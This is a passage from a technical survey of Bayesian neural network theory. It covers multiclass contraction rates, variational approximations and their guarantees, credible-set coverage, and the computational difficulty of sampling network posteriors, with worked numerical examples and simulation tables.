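A rough calculation gives the exponent. If a network approximates $p_k$ to within δ and its output stays above about δ, the divergence at an input is of order $\delta^2/\max(p_k,\delta)$. Averaging this under the small-value bound gives about $\delta^{1+\alpha}$. The network needs about $\delta^{-d/\beta}$ weights, which adds an estimation error of $\delta^{-d/\beta}/n$. Setting this error equal to the averaged divergence gives the stated rate.

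With α = 1, the result is $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, the usual squared rate. This case includes class probabilities that stay above a positive constant. With α = 0, a class may have probability zero on a whole region. For β = 2 and d = 4, the divergence then falls like $n^{-1/3}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. Taking the square root to get a distance gives $n^{-1/6}$ instead of $n^{-1/4}$, or 0.1 instead of 0.032 at a million observations. This is an upper bound for one method, so a different analysis might improve it.

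The Bayesian prior mass condition involves the same divergence, so the same balance would probably appear in a posterior rate. A theorem showing this would need a prior that allows logits of order log n and a network that can approximate the logarithm of a small probability. The theorems of Kong and colleagues, Kong and Kim, and Lee and colleagues assume a bounded logit. Sun and colleagues' general theorem does not obviously need this assumption, but it assumes that a small network approximates the logit well, which is difficult when probabilities are small.

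### More than two classes

With K classes, a network has K outputs $f_1,\dots,f_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^Ke^{f_j}} .$$

Adding the same function to all K logits leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so the data determine only the differences between logits. Kong and colleagues set up this model for general K but prove their theorem for K = 2, where there is only one difference. The other three theorems in the comparison are also for binary outcomes.

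Extending the binary result to K classes seems to require little new work if K is fixed and the logits are bounded. If every output is within ε of its target, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most ε²/2 and the variance of the log-likelihood ratio is at most ε², whatever K is, as in regression with unit noise. The approximating network can consist of K networks side by side, which multiplies the number of weights by about K. If the prior puts enough mass near such a network, the argument for fractional posteriors gives the binary rate with a larger constant. For the ordinary posterior, the proof would also need a new covering bound for K outputs.

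The conversion to labels generalizes as well. If we predict the class with the largest estimated probability, the excess risk is at most

$$\sum_{k=1}^K E|\hat p_k(X)-p_k(X)| ,$$

which for K = 2 is the earlier bound.

But bounded logits become much less plausible as K grows. If all outputs lie in [−3, 3] and there are 1,000 classes, no class can have a probability above 0.29. In image recognition the correct class is often nearly certain, so the other 999 probabilities are close to zero. The small-value problem that Bos and Schmidt-Hieber analyse is therefore normal when there are many classes, and none of the Bayesian theorems compared here covers it.

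## Variational approximations that keep the rate

Sampling from a network posterior is slow, so many users approximate it by optimization instead. In variational inference, the user picks a family $\mathcal S$ of simple distributions over the weights and finds the member closest to the posterior:

$$\hat Q=\arg\min_{Q\in\mathcal S}\mathrm{KL}\big(Q,\Pi_\eta(\cdot\mid\text{data})\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\int\log\frac{dQ}{dP}\,dQ .$$

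The posterior's normalizing integral is intractable, but it only adds a constant to this divergence. In regression with unit noise, minimizing the divergence is therefore the same as minimizing

$$F(Q)=\frac\eta2\sum_{i=1}^n\int\big(Y_i-f_\theta(X_i)\big)^2dQ(\theta)+\mathrm{KL}(Q,\Pi).$$

The first term measures the misfit to the data, and the second penalizes distance from the prior. Up to a constant, −F is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The most common choice for $\mathcal S$ is a mean-field family, in which all weights are independent. The parameters of a Gaussian mean-field family are a mean and a variance for each weight.

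The weights of a network are strongly dependent under the posterior because a change in one unit can compensate for a change in another, so it is not obvious that $\hat Q$ contracts at the same rate as the posterior.

### The condition on the family

For fractional posteriors, the proof takes only a few lines. The Gaussian integral behind the fractional argument implies that $R_n(f)^\eta e^{(1-\eta)nD_\eta(f,f_0)}$ has mean 1 for every f. We average over the prior and apply the identity

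$$\log\int e^{h}\,d\Pi=\sup_Q\Big\{\int h\,dQ-\mathrm{KL}(Q,\Pi)\Big\}.$$

By Jensen's inequality, every distribution Q then satisfies

$$E_{f_0}\int D_\eta(f,f_0)\,dQ\ \le\ \frac1{n(1-\eta)}\,E_{f_0}\Big[-\eta\int\log R_n(f)\,dQ+\mathrm{KL}(Q,\Pi)\Big],$$

even if Q depends on the data. The bracket is F(Q) minus a term that does not involve Q, so $\hat Q$ minimizes it over the family. We can therefore replace $\hat Q$ on the right by any fixed member, which gives

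$$E_{f_0}\int D_\eta(f,f_0)\,d\hat Q\ \le\ \frac1{1-\eta}\inf_{Q\in\mathcal S}\Big\{\frac\eta2\int\|f-f_0\|^2dQ+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,\Pi)}n\Big\}.$$

Alquier and Ridgway proved this general inequality in 2017, and Chérief-Abdellatif (2019), in *Convergence Rates of Variational Inference in Sparse Deep Learning*, applied it to deep networks. The approximation keeps the rate if some $Q^*$ in the family satisfies

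$$\int\|f-f_0\|^2dQ^*\le\varepsilon_n^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q^*,\Pi)\le Cn\varepsilon_n^2 .$$

Chérief-Abdellatif calls this the extended prior mass condition. If the family contains every distribution, we can take $Q^*$ to be the prior restricted to the ball of radius $\varepsilon_n$ around $f_0$. The divergence of $Q^*$ from the prior is then minus the log of the ball's prior probability, so the ordinary prior mass condition is a special case.

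The inequality bounds an average over $\hat Q$, which is a stronger result than contraction. After clipping, it gives the rate for the mean of the draws with no further condition on the tails of the posterior.

### Why independent weights are enough

The proofs of the prior mass condition bound the prior probability of a ball around $f_0$ from below by the probability of a box around one good network, where every weight is within some tolerance of its target. If the weights are independent under the prior, they remain independent when the prior is restricted to this box, so the restricted prior is a mean-field distribution. Its divergence from the prior is exactly minus the log prior probability of the box. A mean-field family that contains the restricted prior therefore keeps the rate that the box argument gives for the exact fractional posterior.

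The variational family need not contain the restricted prior itself. For example, in the earlier example with 42 weights, a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ added 13.8 per weight to the negative log prior mass. A normal distribution centred at 1 with standard deviation $10^{-6}$ also has a divergence of 13.8 from a standard normal prior. The total is about 576 in both cases.

Ignoring even strong correlations between weights adds little to the approximation's divergence from the posterior. Suppose two weights are jointly normal under the posterior with correlation 0.99. The closest product of two normal distributions has the correct mean, and its divergence from the posterior is $-\tfrac12\log(1-0.99^2)$, or about 2. But its standard deviations are about a seventh of the true ones, so an approximation that keeps the rate may still get the spread wrong.

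A product distribution can also ignore symmetry and still keep the rate. A network with 42 hidden units has 42! equivalent orderings, and the distribution can concentrate on just one of them. Leaving out the rest adds at most log(42!), or about 118, which the total of 576 already includes.

### Spike-and-slab weights with a fractional posterior

Chérief-Abdellatif fixes the depth L, the common width w and the number of nonzero weights s. The prior chooses the s positions uniformly and draws the nonzero weights uniformly from [−B, B] with B ≥ 2. The variational family has a distribution over patterns and, given the pattern, an independent uniform distribution on an interval for each nonzero weight. With unit noise and s ≤ n, his bound is

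$$E_{f_0}\int\|f-f_0\|^2d\hat Q\le\frac2{1-\eta}\Big\{\inf_\theta\|f_\theta-f_0\|^2+\Big(1+\frac1\eta\Big)r_n\Big\},$$

$$r_n=\frac sn\Big\{(L+1)\log(Bw)+2\log\big(B(L+1)w\big)+\log\frac{7d(L+1)n}{s}\Big\},$$

where the infimum is over networks of the chosen size.

This theorem's bound can be evaluated numerically, whereas most contraction theorems leave their constants unspecified. Suppose $f_0$ is a network with five inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and 100 nonzero weights between −2 and 2. For η = 1/2 and a million observations, $r_n$ is 0.0035 and the bound is 0.041 on the squared error, or 0.20 on the root mean square error.

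For β-Hölder functions with β < d, the variational approximation achieves the rate $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}\log n$ with Polson and Ročková's architecture. A Gaussian slab with a Gaussian variational family gives the same rate.

Chérief-Abdellatif's proof needs one correction. He assumes random inputs but sets the Rényi divergence equal to a multiple of the squared $L^2$ distance, which is true only when the inputs are fixed. His bound therefore holds as printed for the empirical distance under fixed design. For new inputs, if $|f_0| \le b$ for a known b, we can clip the draws to $[-b, b]$ and use the comparison of Nguyen and colleagues. With η = 1/2 and b = 2, this multiplies his bound by about 2.3 and leaves the rate unchanged.

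### The ordinary posterior

At η = 1 the Gaussian integral gives no bound, so the proof has to start from the contraction of the exact posterior. If a set of functions has probability p under the posterior and q under $\hat Q$, then

$$q\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\hat Q,\Pi(\cdot\mid\text{data}))+\log2}{\log(1/p)} .$$

The exact posterior typically assigns a probability $p$ of about $e^{-cM^2n\varepsilon_n^2}$ to functions farther than $M\varepsilon_n$ from $f_0$. If the divergence in the numerator is of order $n\varepsilon_n^2$, then the variational probability $q$ of these functions is at most of order $1/M^2$. For example, with a divergence of 100 and $p=e^{-1000}$, $q$ could be as high as 10 percent. Because this bound goes to zero only if $M$ grows, many of these theorems replace the constant $M$ with a sequence that tends to infinity, however slowly.

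Bai, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Efficient Variational Inference for Sparse Deep Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, proved a rate for the ordinary posterior and supplied an algorithm. Under their prior, each weight is independently nonzero with probability λ and then comes from a Gaussian with fixed variance. The variational family has the same form, with three parameters per weight: an inclusion probability $\phi_j$, a mean and a variance. The user does not choose s in advance. With T possible weights and any constant c > 0, the theorem sets

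$$\log\frac1\lambda=\log T+c\big\{(L+1)\log w+\log(d\sqrt n)\big\}.$$

Let s be the network size at which the squared approximation error equals

$$r_n=\frac sn\Big\{(L+1)\log w+\log\big(d\sqrt{n/s}\big)\Big\}.$$

The variational posterior $\hat Q$ then has squared Hellinger error of order $r_n\log^{2\delta}n$ for any δ > 1. Tests exist only for networks with at most $s\log^{2\delta-1}n$ nonzero weights, so Bai and colleagues prove separately that $\hat Q$ puts very little probability on networks with more.

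With Schmidt-Hieber's approximation theorem, this gives the rate $(\log^3n/n)^{\beta/(2\beta+d)}\log^\delta n$ for Hölder functions. For β = 1, d = 2 and a million observations, the factor $\log^\delta n$ raises the rate from 0.23 to more than 3. This factor looks avoidable, because under this λ each nonzero weight adds so much to the divergence from the prior that $\hat Q$ can include only a constant multiple of s of them. A smaller sieve, with log covering number of order $nr_n$, would then be enough.

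### The algorithm and one experiment

Gradient descent cannot differentiate through a choice between zero and nonzero. Bai and colleagues therefore use the Gumbel-softmax approximation. For each weight they draw u uniformly from [0,1] and compute

$$\tilde\gamma=\Big[1+\exp\Big\{-\frac1t\Big(\log\frac{\phi}{1-\phi}+\log\frac u{1-u}\Big)\Big\}\Big]^{-1}$$

with temperature t = 0.5. The weight is nonzero if $\tilde\gamma>1/2$, which happens with probability exactly φ. They evaluate the network with this zero-or-one choice and use the smooth $\tilde\gamma$ only to compute gradients. Every φ starts close to 1, since a random start can remove weights before they have become useful. Bai and colleagues conjecture that the approximation preserves the rate, and they found little difference from an exact reparameterization in a linear regression with 200 predictors.

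In one simulation they generated 3,000 observations from

$$Y=\frac{7x_2}{1+x_1^2}+5\sin(x_3x_4)+2x_5+\xi,$$

with standard normal noise and 195 irrelevant inputs. All inputs were independent standard normal variables. They fitted a ReLU network with three hidden layers of seven units, which has 1,527 possible weights, and repeated the experiment 30 times. The test error in the table is a root mean square, so a perfect fit would score 1.

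| Method | Test error | Irrelevant inputs kept | Relevant inputs missed | Nonzero weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bai and colleagues | 1.21 | 0% | 16% | 3.0% |
| Dense variational network | 1.99 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Variational dropout | 1.43 | 98.6% | 0.7% | 46.9% |
| Horseshoe network | 1.66 | – | – | 41.1% |
| Gradual pruning | 1.58 | 82.7% | 1.3% | 30% |
| Lottery-ticket pruning | 1.44 | 83.6% | 0% | 30% |

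The dense variational network had a training error of 0.96, so it overfitted badly. The sparse method had the lowest test error but missed an average of almost one of the five relevant inputs per run. For both pruning methods, Bai and colleagues reported the sparsity level with the best test accuracy, so the comparison does not favour their own method.

The experiment used the theorem's formula for λ with c = 0.1, which gives λ of about 0.0001. The expected number of nonzero weights under the prior is then only about 0.2, whereas the fitted network had about 45. Smaller values of λ gave networks that were too sparse to fit the function, and much larger values led to overfitting.

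### Choosing or combining architectures

A user who does not know β can fit several architectures and compare their ELBOs. Chérief-Abdellatif selects the triple (s, L, w) with the largest ELBO after subtracting $\log(1/\pi_{s,L,w})$, where π is a prior over triples. With unit noise, the selection adds

$$\frac2{\eta(1-\eta)}\cdot\frac{\log(1/\pi_{s,L,w})}n$$

to the bound for the best triple. Under his suggested prior, the architecture in the numerical example has $\log(1/\pi)$ of about 11, so the added term is 0.0001, compared with a bound of 0.041. The selection is adaptive, but the user has to run a separate optimization for every triple.

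Ohn and Lin (2021), in *Adaptive variational Bayes*, combine the fits instead of choosing one, and they work with the ordinary posterior. Let $\alpha_m$ be the prior probability of architecture m and $F_m$ the objective on that architecture alone. A mixture with weights $\gamma_m$ and components $Q_m$ has the objective

$$\sum_m\gamma_m\Big\{F_m(Q_m)+\log\frac{\gamma_m}{\alpha_m}\Big\}.$$

Each component appears only in its own term, so we can optimize the architectures separately and in parallel. The best mixing weights are then proportional to $\alpha_me^{-F_m(\hat Q_m)}$. Three architectures with equal prior probabilities and objectives of 5,000, 4,990 and 4,995 would get weights of 0.00005, 0.993 and 0.007. Differences of this size are small compared with $n$, so one architecture will often dominate the mixture.

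Their general theorem states that the mixture contracts at the smallest sum of approximation and estimation error over all the architectures, multiplied by any sequence tending to infinity. It requires tests for each architecture, a member of each variational family that satisfies the divergence condition, and a prior that penalizes large architectures. For networks, the prior is

$$\alpha_{L,w}\propto\exp\{-a(L+1)^2w^2\log n\},\qquad \theta_j\sim\mathrm{Uniform}[-B_n,B_n],$$

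for some constant a > 0. The variational family gives each weight an independent uniform distribution on a smaller interval. Using Kohler and Langer's approximation theorem, we get the rate $(\log^3n/n)^{\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ if a suitable architecture is among the candidates. The penalty is much weaker than Kong and Kim's. With a = 1, 14 weight matrices and a million observations, going from width 1 to width 2 lowers the log prior by about 8,100, compared with 1.5 million.

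The bound $B_n$ has to grow because the approximating network's weights grow with $n$. Ohn and Lin acknowledge that people rarely use uniform priors in practice and note that standard Gaussian weights would require an approximation theorem with bounded weights. Kong and Kim have since proved one, which makes the divergence condition easy to verify for Gaussian priors. A full proof would also need tests for networks with unbounded weights, perhaps using clipping and the VC dimension as in Kong and Kim's theorem.

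The number of candidates can be small. Ohn and Lin note that spacing the estimation errors by factors of e is enough, which takes about (log n)/2 architectures, or six for a million observations. However, the largest candidates take a lot of computation to fit and are unnecessary if $f_0$ is smooth. In *Early-stopped aggregation*, Ohn, Fan and colleagues (2026) fit the architectures in order of size, stop once the criterion no longer improves, and combine only those already fitted. They prove that the procedure rarely stops before reaching a near-optimal size and that it keeps the adaptive rate.

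### Heavy-tailed weights

The heavy-tailed prior of Castillo and Egels adapts with a single architecture, so its variational version needs only one optimization. Each weight has an independent distribution with density

$$\frac1\varsigma\,h\Big(\frac{x-\mu}\varsigma\Big),$$

where h is the density that defines the prior. The only parameters to fit are the location μ and scale ς of each weight.

The theorem assumes the same scale σ for every weight, as in the main version of their prior, and a finite moment of h of order max(2, 1 + κ), where κ is the tail constant in condition H2. For compositional functions, with $\phi_n$ the rate for the exact fractional posterior, Castillo and Egels obtain

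$$E_{f_0}\int D_\eta(f,f_0)\,d\hat Q\le M\phi_n^2 .$$

The approximation therefore adapts to smoothness and compositional structure as the exact posterior does, and its rate has the same power of log n. As before, clipping converts the result to squared error.

To verify the divergence condition, we can keep the prior distribution for every superfluous weight, which adds nothing to the divergence. Only the weights of the approximating network need distributions that differ from their priors.

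The moment condition excludes Cauchy weights, which the theorem for the exact posterior allows. With Cauchy components, the expected squared residual is infinite for every member of the family, so the objective F has no finite value. A Student density with three degrees of freedom meets the condition but increases the constants. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.3, moving a weight to 1 adds about 1,270 to the divergence, about twice the 630 that each nonzero weight added to the negative log prior mass under a Cauchy prior. Castillo and Egels believe that a more technical proof could weaken the moment condition if the result were stated in probability instead of in expectation.

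### Variational classifiers

Bhattacharya, Liu and Maiti (2020), in *Variational Bayes Neural Network*, study binary classification with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, independent Gaussian priors and a Gaussian mean-field family. (Shrijita Bhattacharya is not the Bhattacharya of *Bayesian fractional posteriors*.) They show that the variational posterior is consistent if the number of units grows slowly enough. The exact posterior gives a Hellinger neighbourhood of radius ε a probability of at least $1-2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$, but for the variational posterior they prove only that this probability tends to one. The inequality between p and q explains the difference, since a divergence of smaller order than n guarantees that q tends to zero, but not that it does so exponentially fast.

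They also prove results for shrinking neighbourhoods, under assumptions on how well a network of the chosen size approximates the true logit. These results give a near-minimax rate only if an approximation theorem guarantees a good enough network for every function in the class. Under the same assumptions, their bound on the excess risk of the variational classifier is the two-thirds power of the bound for the exact posterior, so a bound of 0.001 would become 0.01.

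In *Implicit Generative Prior for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Liu and Wang (2024) likewise prove consistency, both posterior and classification. The classifier's weights are the outputs of a second network, whose input is a short Gaussian vector. Liu and Wang fit the second network and a mean-field approximation for the vector together by maximizing the ELBO. The classifier's weights are dependent under this approximation, even though the vector's components are independent.

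Near-minimax rates are also available for classification. Ohn and Lin apply their method to class probabilities and obtain adaptive near-minimax rates. For fractional posteriors, the general inequality holds for the Bernoulli likelihood once we replace $\tfrac12\|f-f_0\|^2$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is at most $\tfrac18\|f-f_0\|^2$. At η = 1/2 and with C = 1, the extended prior mass condition then gives

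$$E_{f_0}\int\|p_f-p_0\|^2_{L^2(P_X)}\,d\hat Q\le2.2\,\varepsilon_n^2 .$$

This result covers the variational families of Chérief-Abdellatif and of Castillo and Egels, without clipping. The average excess risk of draws from the variational approximation is at most $3\varepsilon_n$, which is the same order as the guarantee for the exact fractional posterior.

### What the optimizer has to achieve

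Except for one result of Chérief-Abdellatif, these theorems are about the exact minimizer $\hat Q$. The objective is not convex in the variational parameters, and no theorem here shows that gradient descent comes close to the global minimum.

His result measures how much an incomplete optimization matters. If the algorithm stops at a distribution whose ELBO is lower than the maximum by G on average, the bound on the squared error increases by

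$$\frac2{\eta(1-\eta)}\cdot\frac Gn$$

for unit noise. With η = 1/2 and a million observations, a shortfall of 1,000 adds 0.008. The rate survives if G is of order $n\varepsilon_n^2$, so the optimizer does not have to find the exact minimum. The argument of Ohn and Lin for the ordinary posterior tolerates a shortfall of the same order, because the shortfall simply adds to the divergence between the approximation and the posterior.

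A bad local optimum can have a much larger shortfall. If the fit collapses to a constant function while $f_0$ has variance 1, the misfit term at η = 1/2 increases by about n/4, or 250,000 for a million observations, and the bound on the squared error increases by about 2. Collapse is a particular risk with the heavy-tailed prior, because its tiny scale makes the gradients vanish if the optimizer starts from the prior.

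The shortfall is unknown in practice because nobody knows the maximum of the ELBO. When the noise variance is known to be 1, the first inequality of this section offers a partial check. It holds for whatever distribution Q the algorithm returns and can be written as

$$E_{f_0}\int D_\eta(f,f_0)\,dQ\le\frac{E_{f_0}\big[F(Q)-\eta n/2\big]}{n(1-\eta)} .$$

The user can compute $F(Q)-\eta n/2$ to check how large the expected Rényi divergence can be. If this quantity averages 1,000 over data sets for a million observations and η = 1/2, the expected divergence is at most 0.002, whether or not the optimizer found the minimum. The check is rough for a single data set, because noise alone changes F(Q) by about 350. An error of 1 percent in the noise variance changes the result by about 2,500.

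## Credible sets and posterior sampling

A 95 percent credible set is a set of functions that holds 95 percent of the posterior probability. It has correct coverage if it contains the true function $f_0$ in 95 percent of data sets generated from $f_0$. Coverage is close to 95 percent in the one-parameter normal example, but for functions it can be very far from that, even when the posterior contracts at the best possible rate. The intervals of Nguyen and colleagues that missed the notch are a small example.

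### Why contraction does not give coverage

A credible ball centred at the posterior mean covers $f_0$ if its radius exceeds the distance from the posterior mean to $f_0$. Contraction at rate $\varepsilon_n$ bounds the radius, and usually this distance, by a multiple of $\varepsilon_n$. But it gives no lower bound on the radius, so the ball can be far too small to cover $f_0$.

Coverage can fail almost completely in Castillo's white noise model. If the true smoothness is β = 1, n = 1,000,000 and the Gaussian prior presumes smoothness a = 3, the posterior mean is about 0.14 from the truth, but the radius of the credible ball is of order $n^{-a/(2a+1)}$, or 0.003. The truth is then about 50 radii from the centre, and the coverage is practically zero. With a = 1/2, the systematic error is only about 0.001 and the radius is 0.03, so the ball covers the truth but is three times as wide as for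 a = 1. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2013), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, report that priors rougher than the truth typically give good coverage, while smoother ones can give none.

### Why adaptive sets cannot always cover

When β is unknown, we would like a set that always covers $f_0$ and is small whenever $f_0$ is smooth. *On adaptive inference and confidence bands* (Hoffmann and Nickl, 2011) presents a theorem of Low that rules this out for bands around a density. If a band covers every function in a Hölder ball with at least a fixed probability, its width cannot shrink at the faster minimax rate over a smoother Hölder ball inside the first.

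A regression example with one uniformly distributed input, unit noise and a million observations shows why. Adding a triangular spike of height 0.01 with slopes of 1 to a smooth function f gives a second function g. The spike is so narrow that any test between f and g has error probabilities that sum to at least 0.68. A band that covers each function 95 percent of the time must therefore contain both in at least 58 percent of data sets generated from f, and whenever it contains both, it is at least 0.01 wide. The minimax rate for β = 2 at this sample size is 0.004. As n grows, the height of the smallest detectable spike falls only like $n^{-1/3}$, so the ratio of the required width to the minimax rate grows as a power of n.

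For $L^2$ balls the obstacle is weaker, because a single narrow spike hardly changes the $L^2$ distance. Bull and Nickl (2011), in *Adaptive Confidence Sets in L^2*, show that for densities of one variable, such sets can adapt between smoothness $\beta_0$ and $2\beta_0$ without further conditions. Adapting beyond $2\beta_0$ requires excluding the rough functions that lie within order $n^{-\beta_0/(2\beta_0+1/2)}$ of the smoother class.

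The same kind of limit applies to networks. The prior of Castillo and Egels adapts to every β > 0, a range far wider than a factor of two, so its credible balls cannot all be near-minimax in size and still cover every Hölder function uniformly. Enlarging them by a power of log n does not help, because they are too small by a factor that is a power of n.

Some functions therefore have to be left out. Szabó and colleagues do this in the white noise model with a prior whose smoothness is estimated from the data. They require the coefficients $f_k$ of the true function to have a "polished tail", meaning that for some constants $L_0$, $N_0$ and ρ,

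$$\sum_{k\ge N}f_k^2\le L_0\sum_{k=N}^{\rho N}f_k^2\qquad\text{for all }N\ge N_0 .$$

Without such a condition, the coefficients could be zero from the 20th to the 100th and nonzero after that. If we can estimate only the first 100 from the data, the function looks smoother than it is, and the credible ball becomes too small. Under the condition, credible balls enlarged by a constant factor cover the true function at every smoothness level. The excluded functions are improbable under each of the priors, and excluding them does not make estimation easier.

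*Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016) uses a more general version of the condition. The condition has no obvious counterpart for a deep network, which has no fixed sequence of coefficients.

### Averages and squared norms

Coverage is easier to prove for a single number computed from f. Wang and Ročková (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning*, prove a Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which states that the posterior of such a number is approximately normal and that its credible intervals have the right coverage. They treat two functionals:

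$$\Psi_1(f)=\frac1n\sum_i f(x_i),\qquad \Psi_2(f)=\frac1n\sum_i f(x_i)^2 .$$

Both results are for regression with fixed inputs and unit noise. The true function is β-Hölder with β < d and has a known bound. The prior is Polson and Ročková's spike-and-slab prior, except that the output layer is fully connected and has standard normal weights. The theorem for $\Psi_2$ also requires β > d/2. Each result has versions for known and unknown β.

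For $\Psi_1$, the posterior is approximately normal with mean $\bar Y$, the average output, and standard deviation $n^{-1/2}$. At n = 10,000, the 95 percent interval is $\bar Y\pm0.02$. This is the usual interval computed without a network, so the theorem shows that the deep prior does not make it worse. The proof shifts f by a constant of order $n^{-1/2}$, which changes only the output bias and barely affects the prior density of that bias. A weighted average with non-constant weights would need a shift by a non-constant function, which the units in the last hidden layer may be unable to reproduce. Wang and Ročková leave that case open.

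For $\Psi_2$, the limiting standard deviation is $2\|f_0\|_n/\sqrt n$. Expanding the square leaves a remainder $\|f-f_0\|_n^2$, which has to be smaller than $n^{-1/2}$. Contraction bounds this remainder by a multiple of $\varepsilon_n^2$, so the requirement becomes β > d/2. The extra log n factor from the gap in Polson and Ročková's adaptive proof does not change this condition.

The logarithmic factors matter in practice. For β = 2, d = 3 and $n = 10^6$, $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.001, but $\varepsilon_n^2$ is about 0.07 even with the log power for known β. Ignoring constants, $\varepsilon_n^2$ does not fall below $n^{-1/2}$ until n reaches about $10^{60}$.

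### A posterior on the last layer

For the whole function, Franssen and Szabó (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks*, prove coverage for a simpler procedure:

1. Split the data and train a network on the first part.
2. Remove the output layer and treat the $k=n^{d/(2\beta+d)}$ units below it as fixed basis functions.
3. Put a prior on the k output weights and compute their posterior from the second part.

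With normal weights this posterior has a closed form, so the network has to be trained only once.

The theorem assumes that β and the noise variance are known, that the inputs are uniformly distributed and that training comes close to the best sparse network. The basis functions must also be nearly orthogonal. Without this condition, one could add a final hidden layer with a single unit, which can leave the fitted function unchanged but reduces the posterior to one uncertain weight.

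Under these assumptions, the posterior contracts at the rate $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}\log^3n$, up to a factor that grows arbitrarily slowly. Credible balls cover $f_0$ with any chosen probability once their radius is multiplied by a large enough constant times $\log^3n$. At $n = 10{,}000$, $\log^3n$ is about 781.

Some enlargement appears necessary. Franssen and Szabó simulated two functions of one variable with smoothness 1, using ordinary dense networks and 1,000 repetitions. The table gives the coverage of the 95 percent balls.

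| Radius multiplied by | First function, n = 1,000 | n = 50,000 | Second function, n = 1,000 | n = 50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $\sqrt{\log n}$ | 89.3% | 92.8% | 83.4% | 0.3% |
| log n | 95.1% | 100% | 93.4% | 100% |

At n = 50,000, the posterior mean was on average 2.5 radii from the first function and 3.8 from the second. The posterior accounts for uncertainty in the output weights but treats the basis functions as known. If no combination of them comes close to $f_0$, the posterior does not reflect the resulting approximation error.

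Many users skip the data split and fit the last layer to the same data that trained the features. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) examines this practice in graph neural networks with a mean-field approximation on the output layer, and explains that the classical Bernstein–von Mises theorem does not cover it. *Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems from Stein's method* (2026) adds to the general theory with a new way to prove such theorems, which it applies to white noise and histogram priors.

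### How a fractional power changes the width

A fractional posterior behaves as if there were only ηn observations. In the one-parameter normal model, this lengthens credible intervals by a factor of $1/\sqrt\eta$ and barely moves their centre. At η = 1/2 the intervals are 41 percent longer, and a nominal 95 percent interval covers the true parameter 99.4 percent of the time. At η = 0.9 its coverage is 96.1 percent.

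*Semiparametric inference using fractional posteriors* proves the same lengthening of credible intervals for smooth functionals under Gaussian process and histogram priors. Multiplying the interval's length by $\sqrt\eta$, while keeping it around a suitable centre, restores the correct coverage and the optimal length. This correction is not enough for credible sets for the whole function, because the main problem there may be bias, which rescaling the width by a constant does not remove.

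The choice of η matters much less for predicting new outcomes. With n = 1,000, the predictive variance in the normal model is 1.001 for η = 1 and 1.002 for η = 1/2, since almost all of it is noise. McLatchie and Fong (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, show more generally that tempering hardly affects predictions in moderate to large samples. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, write that how to choose the power in practice remains open, and give conditions under which the posterior mean is still asymptotically normal when the data determine the power.

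### Why network posteriors are hard to sample

All of this assumes that the user can compute the posterior. Under a spike-and-slab prior, a sampler has to search an enormous number of patterns of zeros, but this alone does not make sampling slow. *On the Computational Complexity of High-Dimensional Bayesian Variable Selection* (2015) proves rapid mixing for sparse linear regression, meaning that the chain soon approaches the posterior, under conditions that also guarantee that the posterior identifies the correct set of variables. But in a network, reordering ten hidden units gives up to 3.6 million equivalent patterns, so the posterior cannot single out one of them.

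Continuous priors avoid the patterns but still give posteriors with many modes. Modes that are reordered copies of the same network don't harm prediction, because a chain needs to visit only one of them. The difficulty comes from modes that represent different functions. Rescaling also creates long curved ridges of equivalent weights, although a Gaussian prior favours the point on each ridge where incoming and outgoing weights are balanced. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) analyses this balancing. It uses 8 million draws from 8,000 chains to map the posterior of one network with four hidden layers on a small data set.

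A random width also makes sampling harder because a new unit needs suitable weights as soon as it is added. Suppose the current fit is good, n = 10,000, and a proposed unit shifts the function by c on half of the inputs. The log likelihood then falls by about 2,500c², so the sampler will usually reject the unit unless |c| is below about 0.02. If c is standard normal, |c| is that small in 1.6 percent of proposals. Removing a useful unit lowers the log likelihood by a similar amount.

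It is also hard to tell whether a chain has reached the posterior. The test in *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks* (2023) is reliable only for artificial data generated by a known network. If that network's weights were drawn from the prior, they are also a draw from the posterior and can serve as a reference point for the chain.

### A polynomial-time result

In *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling*, McDonald and Barron (2024) identify a case in which sampling takes polynomial time. Their network has one hidden layer of k units with fixed output weights ±V/k. Each unit j has an incoming weight vector $w_j$ with a uniform prior on the $\ell_1$ unit ball. The activation must have two bounded derivatives, which excludes the ReLU but allows tanh.

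Standard samplers provably work well for log-concave densities, whose logarithm has no separate peaks. The posterior here is not log-concave because the activation is curved. McDonald and Barron add an auxiliary variable for each observation i and unit j, which in the simplest version is

$$\zeta_{ij}\sim N(w_j\cdot x_i,\,1/\rho).$$

Given these variables, the log density of the weights gains the term $-\tfrac\rho2\sum_{i,j}(\zeta_{ij}-w_j\cdot x_i)^2$. For large enough ρ, this outweighs the curvature of the activation and makes the density log-concave. With a bounded version of the variables, their own distribution is log-concave too if

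$$kd\ge C(\eta n)^2 .$$

One can then draw the auxiliary variables first and the weights second.

The theorem also requires $k\log(2kd/\delta)\le\eta n$ for some δ of at most 0.05, so the number of inputs, d, must be much larger than the sample size. With V = 1, η = 1, n = 10,000 and the most favourable constants, d must be at least about 40 million, whereas the contraction theorems for Hölder functions keep d fixed. McDonald and Barron have error bounds for a discrete version of the prior, but could not obtain those bounds and polynomial-time sampling together. The theorem's condition is sufficient, so it does not show that sampling is slow for smaller d.

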